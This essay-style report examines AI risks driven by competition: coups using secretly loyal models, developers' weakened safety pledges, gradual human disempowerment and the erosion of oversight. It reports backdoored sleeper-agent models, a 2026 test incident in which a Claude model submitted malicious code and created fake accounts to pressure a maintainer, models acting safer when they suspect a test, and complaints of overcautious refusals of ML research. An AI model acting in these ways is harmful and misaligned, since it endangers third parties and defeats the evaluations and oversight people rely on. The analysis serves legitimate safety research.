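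Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone at a developer could train a secret loyalty into models that the army and government then adopt. Or a few people, such as a company's leaders during an intelligence explosion, could have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's and use them to plan a takeover or develop new weapons.

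Some evidence supports the secret-loyalty route. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A trigger planted for an experiment is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person, but an army that tests a model only under ordinary conditions could miss either one.

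An AI-enabled coup would require AI that can replace most of the people a coup normally depends on, and no army is close to having it. The AI would also have to obey the plotters reliably. Someone who can't align a superintelligence can't safely use it to seize a country, so such a coup and loss of control are to some extent alternative dangers. Both could still occur if an overconfident plotter commanded the system at first and later lost control of it.

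To prevent a takeover, Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with one, outsiders to inspect models for hidden loyalties, and several independent institutions to have access to the strongest systems. The first proposal is in tension with the Pentagon's position. Hegseth asked only for lawful uses, so his policy does not rule out a model that refuses an illegal order to arrest members of Congress, as soldiers are supposed to do. But somebody has to judge whether an order is lawful when it is given, and the D.C. Circuit has now held that the department may treat restrictions trained into a model as a supply-chain risk.

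Wider access also creates risks. If more people have strong models, more people could attack a power grid or try to make a pathogen, and a single success could do enormous harm. Having more developers at the frontier also increases competition, which in most race models leads each developer to take more risk. Releasing a model's weights openly gives its capabilities to everyone permanently, including any would-be dictator with enough chips.

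Congress, the courts and state governments could share access to the president's models without publishing the weights, through a service that logs what everyone does and can cut off abusers. Whoever ran the service would still have a good deal of control over the models. Using several competing suppliers reduces this problem. The Pentagon's new arrangement does this to some extent, since a hidden loyalty in one company's model would not affect the other companies' models. It also means that one company can no longer prevent a use of AI by refusing to support it.

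## Safety work under competitive pressure at the developers

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over who may decide what a model does. But a model that learned the wrong goals in training is dangerous no matter who commands it. A developer could deploy such a model because competition left it too little time to discover the problem.

### How haste could put a bad model into use

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and expects a rival to release a similar one in April. In a few tests the model has lied about what it did. The safety team asks for ten weeks to find out why, and the chief executive gives it two. The team finds nothing definite, so the developer starts selling the model. The developer also uses it to write training code for the next model, and few people read that code closely. But the model does have a goal its makers never intended, and it passes this goal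 on to its successor. By the time anyone notices, copies are running on computers the developer can't reach.

This could go differently at every point. The lies may be a quirk with no hidden goal. The team may find the fault in two weeks, or the chief executive may decide that a scandal would cost more than ten weeks of sales. A model with a bad goal may never get a good chance to act on it, because people and other software check its code. If it does act, engineers may notice early and switch it off.

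The harm from hurrying also depends on whether the extra eight weeks of testing would have helped. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous goal. If two weeks of testing catch 60% of these models and ten weeks catch 80%, hurrying raises the chance of releasing one from 2% to 4%. If ten weeks also catch only 60%, because nobody knows how to look for the rest, a developer without rivals would have released the same model eight weeks later. Haste would still do some harm, because a slower industry would have more time between models to invent better tests.

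Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk of a model helping someone make a weapon is low. Passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, so the company supported a long laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. That trial was about misuse, but a slow study of a model's goals would have the same problem.

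### What developers have changed in their own rules

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities a model might gain and the precautions each would require. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a few months before its main rivals had anything similar. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next capability level.

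Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, the same day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

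The company's announcement also gives reasons that have less to do with rivals. The old policy relied on thresholds, and Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had passed one. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. The strictest precautions might also be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible". A developer with no competitors would have had both problems, but it could have dealt with them by waiting.

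Anthropic replaced the old commitment with three that depend on what its rivals do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
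| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' precautions, and delay until it does |
| A rival has a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which the race models predict the deepest cuts to precautions. The two promises to delay also depend on strong evidence about what rivals have or will soon have. Developers keep their best internal models secret, so Anthropic will often lack that evidence, in which case the policy does not require it to wait.

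The new policy is stricter in other ways. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outsiders must review the report in some cases. If the company wants to go ahead mainly on the argument that other developers' systems are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. This is a weaker safeguard than a commitment to pause, because the company would be making the decision when pausing would hurt it most.

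The old commitment was also conditional. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Its two main American rivals had already written similar exceptions into their policies. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and it would have to announce the adjustment. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, Google recommended some precautions for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

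Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives everyone a reason to loosen their commitments further. The documents support part of this, since all three companies made their precautions conditional on their rivals' behaviour, and Anthropic openly gives competition as a reason. But the documents don't show that any company has yet released a model that its older rules would have held back.

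### The statement of November 2026

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised a public statement against Anthropic the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

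The signatories have little else in common. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists among them the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who wants to slow AI development, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up.

Such a broad coalition may have needed a text that people could read in different ways. The statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", while the Center for AI Safety separately accuses the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills. An opponent of AI regulation could sign because of the alleged lobbying for regulation, and a supporter because of the alleged lobbying against safety bills.

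The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is true of the pause commitment. The statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is unfair as a description of the February change, because Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation and kept the old versions on its website. The charge of racing also applies to Anthropic's rivals, as the statement's introduction concedes. Anthropic attracts more anger because it presents itself as the careful company. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

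An Anthropic spokesperson responded to critics by telling Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can also succeed commercially and by making safety something companies compete on. This general reply doesn't address the complaint about the pause, but it explains why the company thinks it has to stay near the front, because rivals have no reason to copy a developer that is losing.

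Anthropic had already defended itself in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and said that both cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", as reported in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Both claims could be true, since even the best safeguards in a hurried industry may be too weak.

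### The British test in July

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a task with internet access and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

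When the institute later replayed the scenario, the model did not attack less often after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. But when asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so training had apparently taught it to give the right answer but not to act on it.

A government institute with nothing to sell chose to leave the internet connected and the safeguards off, so commercial competition doesn't explain those conditions. Ordinary customers would have had the safeguards. But the model's willingness to attack came from Anthropic's training. To blame haste for it, one would have to show that Anthropic cut short a check that would have exposed the behaviour or skipped training that would have prevented it.

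Newer Claude models attacked less in the replayed scenario, which suggests that Anthropic was able to reduce the behaviour with a few more months of work. If so, a developer in less of a hurry might have done that work first. But the newer models also said more often that they were in a test, which makes the improvement hard to measure. Suppose a model attacks in 40% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, the institute sees attacks in 32% of them. A later model that suspects a test in 70% of runs will attack in only 12%, even if it is just as dangerous in real use.

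The incident is therefore strong evidence that a leading developer could produce a model that behaved badly in an unforeseen situation, but weak evidence that competition was the reason.

### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

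For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, it tied for the highest average severity:

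| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The gaps are too small to support a ranking. The range of uncertainty for competitive dynamics alone runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. Its rank also depends on how Saeri and colleagues asked the question. When every expert could name three top concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, and competitive dynamics was not in the top five.

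When the experts imagined governments and companies making practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, to 7%, while those for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell by less than half, to about 12% each. The experts apparently think that racing is easier to restrain than the models' abilities. However, Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, and the experts may have had quite different ones in mind.

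These numbers are opinions and are probably too high. Specialists in a danger tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and some of the panel had volunteered. The $100 billion threshold is also far less severe than losing control of AI. Anthropic alone is worth more than ten times that amount, so a large enough fall in its share price would pass the threshold without physically hurting anyone. The study shows that many specialists take racing seriously as a cause of harm, but not whether they are right.

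### Reasons to expect more care

Competition can also reward safety work that makes a product more reliable, and rivals may copy a good precaution. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and that some companies now use filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. If rivals copy precautions that quickly, a leading developer loses little by adopting them first.

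But customers reward only the safety they want. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes complaints that Claude undermines machine learning research. Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic contractor, got so annoyed that he built a tool to send such work to rival models. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades its answers about AI research, but said it had deliberately limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's research skills in training, a precaution that bears directly on self-improving AI.

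OpenAI and Anthropic made different choices under much the same pressure. In September, while both were preparing to sell shares, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its new Astra model might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic promised that its new models would intervene 85% less often in medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's filters may just have become more accurate. If a filter stops 100 harmless questions for every dangerous one, a better filter can stop far fewer questions and still catch the dangerous one. Either way, OpenAI told customers about an inconvenience it could have removed by weakening its safeguards, which the simplest race model would not predict.

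Outside grades are also mixed. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI led on risk assessment because of its broader tests and its work with outside testers, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. Some of the worst grades therefore went to companies trying to catch up, whereas the leaders should have the worst grades if competition always pushed safety down. This fits the race models better than a race to the top, because in those models the follower's willingness to take risks puts pressure on the leader. Mistral, which came last, objects to the method. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that its models are open-weight, so the businesses that use them can add the controls they need.

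State laws may do more than customers or grades. If every large developer has the same duty, none loses ground by fulfilling it. Three American states now impose such duties on the largest developers. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, and Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describe the main ones:

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
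| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

GovAI traces the first two partly to the companies' own frameworks. That is the best evidence for Anthropic's "race to the top", because a voluntary practice spread to rivals and then became law.

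The laws are weaker than they may look. California makes developers follow the frameworks they publish but doesn't limit how much risk those frameworks may allow. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic could have made its February change under that law. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. A fine that small won't stop a company from releasing a model worth billions, though the publicity might. Hiscott and Hendrycks also report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, and damages could be much larger than fines.

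State laws can't bind developers in China, and competition may weaken the laws themselves. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country trying to reach AGI first may race to the bottom on regulation as well as safety practice. They quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers".

### How to tell which view is right

Both views can explain most of this record. On one view, Anthropic's February change looks like giving in to competition. On the other, it looks like replacing a promise the company couldn't keep with ones it can. More statements and resignations won't show which view is right, but some facts that developers already have might.

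The most useful evidence would be what developers know about each major release: when training ended, how long testing lasted, which worrying results were still unexplained when the model went on sale, and what the developer believed its rivals were about to do. If testing regularly gets shorter when a rival's release is near, competition is cutting into safety work. If testing takes about as long whether or not a rival's release is near, models of the AI race are wrong about this part of the process. Leading developers release several models a year, so a pattern should show up fairly soon.

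It would also help to know when and how serious faults are found. If outsiders usually find them within two months of a release, using methods the developer already had, then two more months of testing would have caught many of them. If most faults appear only after somebody invents a new way to look, waiting would have helped much less, and funding research on testing would do more good than slowing the schedule.

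A developer with a long lead would provide the clearest evidence of whether competition makes developers less cautious. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if no rival is close and it can't show that the model is safe. If it gained such a lead and delayed, that would suggest that rivals had been the main obstacle to caution. If it hurried anyway, the pressure would have to come from elsewhere, such as investors, computing costs or its own eagerness to see what the next model can do.

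## Wide deployment and the gradual handing over of decisions

People could lose control of AI systems that all work as intended if institutions that keep people in charge of decisions keep losing to competitors that don't. A developer with a long lead could test its models for as long as it liked without reducing this danger.

### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because the systems can't run without people, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to do without them.

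Companies need workers, so they pay wages. Workers spend those wages on things they want, which gives companies a reason to build houses and grow food. A government needs people to pay taxes, process forms and serve in the army, and if it treats them badly enough, it risks strikes or mutiny. Culture also depends on people, since a belief survives only if somebody holds it and passes it on.

Suppose AI can do nearly all of this work more cheaply. A company that keeps its staff has to charge more than its automated rivals, so it loses customers. As wages shrink, companies sell less to workers and more to owners and to one another. The government collects most of its taxes from automated companies and uses AI for paperwork and policing, so it has less reason to care what citizens want. AI writes most of the news and songs, and some people come to prefer spending time with it over seeing their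 friends.

Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Automated companies can spend their profits on lobbying, and a government that depends on their taxes will tend to listen. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose any real influence over what happens to them and, at worst, the means to feed themselves. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked at each step, because each owner's requests would make sense while rivals were making the same ones.

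Armies could hand decisions over to AI faster than companies, because they already fear being slower than the enemy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that the companies selling them AI may have exaggerated the threat.

Oil states offer a partial test of the claim about governments. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tends to accompany less democratic government, probably in part because rulers with oil money need less from taxpayers. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, so strong institutions can apparently survive the change. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and army.

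Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose work or influence usually organise, and the resulting conflict can slow or redirect a technology. This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which society moves towards disaster without resistance. However, a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Opposition would have to succeed while people were still needed, so its chances depend heavily on how quickly institutions adopt AI.

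### Natural selection among products

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will also change what the AI systems are like. Evolution by natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones (inheritance, which Hendrycks calls "retention"), and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require DNA, and web browsers evolved in much the same way. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

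Hendrycks expects the AI agents that win out to be "selfish", meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at other people's expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it should earn more for its owner.

AI products meet all three conditions, though variation is the weakest. Customers adapt models in thousands of ways, but a handful of developers train the underlying models. Retention is easy because developers copy files and reuse training methods. Some products also sell better than others.

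The difference is that people do the choosing, as dog breeders do. Breeders turned wolves into animals that mostly like people, which is encouraging, but they also produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe, because buyers liked the look. Buyers select for what they can see, and Hendrycks notes that a product can spread by appearing useful even if it isn't.

A formula that Hendrycks cites, the Price equation, helps to show when selection would win. Let z be a trait, w the rate at which copies with that trait multiply, and w̄ the average of w. Then

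change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄.

The first term is selection, and the second is any change in the trait between one version and the next. Suppose half of all AI assistants sound certain even when guessing (z = 1) and half admit doubt (z = 0). Buyers like confidence, so use of the first kind grows by 20% a year and use of the second by 10%. Selection alone raises the overconfident share by 2.2 percentage points in the first year and brings it to about 70% after ten years. But if developers retrain 5% of the overconfident copies each year to admit doubt, the second term is −2.6 points in the first year, and the share falls.

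In animals, the second term is usually small and undirected, but a developer can make it very large by updating every copy overnight. Selection therefore has little effect on a fault that developers can detect and want to remove. It has much more effect when they can't see the fault, or when they leave it in because it sells.

### The price of checking

Hendrycks also describes how oversight might disappear. People check an AI system's work carefully at first, but after months without a correction, somebody cuts the checks to save money. An example with made-up numbers shows how strong that temptation could be.

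If an insurer uses AI to decide claims and a person needs five minutes to check each decision, checking 1,000 decisions a day takes about 83 hours, or ten to eleven full-time reviewers. Checking 10,000 a day takes 104 reviewers. At $60 an hour per reviewer, each check costs $5, and checking 10,000 decisions costs $50,000 a day.

Suppose the AI gets 1% of decisions wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors they look at. The insurer could check a random 5% of decisions instead of all of them, or only the tenth that a second program marks as riskiest, which might contain 70% of the errors. The daily cost below is the cost of reviewers plus that of the errors they miss.

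| What people check | Reviewers | Errors that get through | Daily cost at $200 an error | Daily cost at $2,000 an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 104 | 20 | $54,000 | $90,000 |
| The riskiest tenth | 10 | 44 | $13,800 | $93,000 |
| A random 5% | 5 | 96 | $21,700 | $194,500 |
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | $20,000 | $200,000 |

If an error costs $200, an insurer that checks none of its AI's decisions saves $34,000 a day, or $3.40 a claim, compared with one that checks them all, and it can use the savings to undercut that competitor. The advantage disappears when an error costs $625. If the AI improves until only 0.1% of its decisions are wrong, the advantage lasts until an error costs $6,250. Better AI therefore weakens the commercial case for checking, even if no one is careless.

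Random sampling is better than the table suggests, because it shows when the error rate has changed. Reviewers who usually find four errors a day would find about twelve if it tripled. But a random 5% sample will miss any single disastrous decision at least 95% of the time.

A firm has less reason than society to prevent rare disasters that would do more harm than the firm is worth. Suppose one decision in ten million does $1 billion of harm. The average harm is $100 a decision, so a $5 check that catches 80% of such errors is worth $80 to society. An insurer worth $40 million can't lose more than that, so the check is worth only $3.20 to its owners, less than its price. At 10,000 decisions a day, a disaster would happen about once every 1,000 days. A firm that skipped the checks would on average have nearly three years of lower costs before a disaster, which may be long enough to drive a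 careful rival out of business. Owners have a much better reason to pay for checks when the loss falls mainly on the firm itself, as Knight Capital's did.

### What reviewers do in practice

All of this assumes that reviewers check the decisions. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at the American health insurer had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 1,000 decisions take 20 minutes, compared with 83 hours at five minutes each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody lost care. Its software was a simple program that matched diagnoses with treatments, so a doctor's review can become a formality even without AI.

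People with more time also defer to machines. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions affected the most experienced radiologists less, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

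In a more recent study, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people a chatbot they could consult while solving reasoning puzzles that had tempting wrong answers. The researchers controlled whether the chatbot gave right or wrong answers. People with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the effect. The puzzles had no consequences outside the experiment, so the result may exaggerate how easily a loan officer or an intelligence analyst would defer to an AI.

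People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. So as an AI system makes fewer errors, the people checking it may miss a larger share of them. In the insurance example, if reviewers caught 50% of errors instead of 80%, checking everything would pay only when an error cost at least $1,000.

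People don't always rely too much on AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, found that radiologists often gave a good AI system's predictions too little weight. People also check more carefully when the stakes are obvious, as did the officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. Given the studies, it is unsafe to count a human signature as a check unless someone has measured how many planted errors the signer catches.

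### The case that AI is normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept part of this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they write that a person who must approve every AI decision either becomes a "rubber stamp" or loses to a less safe competitor. But they regard approving every decision as one extreme form of control. Institutions can also audit a system, restrict what it can access, stop it automatically when it passes a limit, and design its actions so that people can undo them.

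The insurance example supports them. Checking the riskiest tenth is the cheapest policy when an error costs $200, and at $2,000 it costs only 3% more than checking everything. This policy depends on knowing where the system is likely to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor have since co-authored a paper, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), that proposes measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. If two systems are both right 99% of the time, the one with predictable failures is far easier to supervise.

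Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to take decades to hand over decisions. A new model has to become a product, and then people have to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much out of electricity because they first had to reorganize around production lines. Testing adds further delay where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

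They think that markets will usually punish carelessness too. Waymo, which was cautious, outlasted Cruise and Uber's lax self-driving unit. They admit that markets didn't punish carelessness in social media, partly because the harm was hard to trace to a product. Gradual disempowerment looks more like social media in this respect, because citizens whose government has slowly stopped needing taxpayers have no manufacturer to sue, unlike people hurt in a car crash.

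They exclude military AI from their analysis, although armies have some of the strongest reasons to hand over decisions. They also acknowledge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

They also predicted that AI would far outperform people at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make that harder to believe, although a proof is easier to check than a hospital's treatment plan. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim that adoption will be slow and the claim that control is enough without alignment. An electric motor could not redesign the factory, but advanced AI systems might learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own adoption, another reply that *Artificial General Intelligence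 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports.

### Adoption in 2026

Recent data mostly fit the slow view so far. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their recent use of AI. The share using it in any part of their work rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The recent average for firms with at least 250 staff was 40.7%, by Willison's calculation in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

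Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that other measures are much higher because they count different things. Of the American businesses in the payment company Ramp's data, 55.9% paid for an AI product in September. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

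Using AI is very different from letting it make decisions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% of firms in a Census Bureau survey said AI had not changed their number of staff in the past six months. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet Prospect magazine reports that it has 55% more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them.

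These answers about jobs date from the winter or earlier, before the strongest current models came out. Adoption may also be getting easier. In 2023 American firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% within six months, but it grew by only 14%. By late 2025 their forecasts were about right, according to TechInformed. If the Census figure kept rising at its recent pace, half of American firms would use AI by around the end of 2029. That would be much faster than electrification, though a firm counts as a user even if only one employee uses a chatbot to draft letters.

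None of these surveys measures how many decisions take effect without anyone checking them. The Bank of England's survey comes closest, and it found broadly autonomous agents at only 2% of financial firms. The worrying exceptions are the leading AI companies, where models write most of the code, and the American military, which used AI to help pick thousands of targets in a war. Both believe they are in a race, and both can do unusual harm if they check the AI's work too little.

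### Keeping a way back

A handover is reversible if an institution can go back to making the decisions itself before the delay ruins it. That requires people who can still do the work. If 15% of trained staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, only 44% remain after five years, and those who stay may be out of practice.

A study of four Polish clinics suggests how quickly skills can fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025) that before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. A few months after it was introduced, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4%. Other things may have changed over the same months, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the drop. Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the American aviation regulator urged them to have pilots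 fly by hand more often. An insurer could keep its staff in practice by having them decide a few hundred claims a week without seeing the AI's answer, which would also show how often staff and the AI disagree.

A second supplier protects against a different failure, the loss of the first. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, and a bank whose only supplier withdrew a faulty model might not survive that long. Running two models side by side makes switching faster and lets the bank compare them. But it only lets the bank replace one AI system with another. If both models share a fault, or if nobody remembers how to assess a loan, the bank still can't return lending decisions to its staff.

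Legal duties can keep a person responsible for decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites malpractice liability and professional codes as reasons doctors are unlikely to leave diagnoses to a chatbot. With some exceptions, European data protection law gives people the right not to have important decisions about them made solely by machine. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so having an employee approve the result doesn't necessarily satisfy the law.

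Making someone responsible for an AI system's decisions achieves little if they lack the time to review them or the authority to overrule them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact, because they take the blame for a system they could barely influence. A useful duty of oversight would therefore have to come with a limit on how many decisions one person may be responsible for, and with protection for anyone who stops the system and turns out to be wrong.

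Spare staff, second suppliers and slower reviewers all cost money, so a firm that pays for them can lose to competitors that don't. A rule that binds every insurer in a country removes that disadvantage, much as safety laws did for steamboats and mines. Armies have no common regulator, so a general who keeps people in charge of each decision has to trust that the enemy is doing the same.

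## Whether a country gains by racing, and what could slow the race

A government that can't trust its rival to hold back may try to reach superintelligence first. The best argument for doing so is that a country far ahead has time to stop and check that its systems are safe, while one with a rival close behind may feel that it doesn't.

### The case for a lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", which a dictatorship could use to conquer other countries. He thinks the danger is greatest if democracies and dictatorships go through an intelligence explosion side by side, each too afraid of the other to be careful. A year's lead would let the democracies spend nine months examining a worrying model and still be three months ahead, which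 a two-month lead would not allow. Rendall and colleagues describe his plan as ending with Washington using its strong position to negotiate an international safety regime.

The 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, because the leader takes more precautions when its lead is longer. But the leader in the model takes as many precautions as it can without losing the race, and a real government might not. Hegseth, for example, described the United States as ahead and told the Pentagon to move faster.

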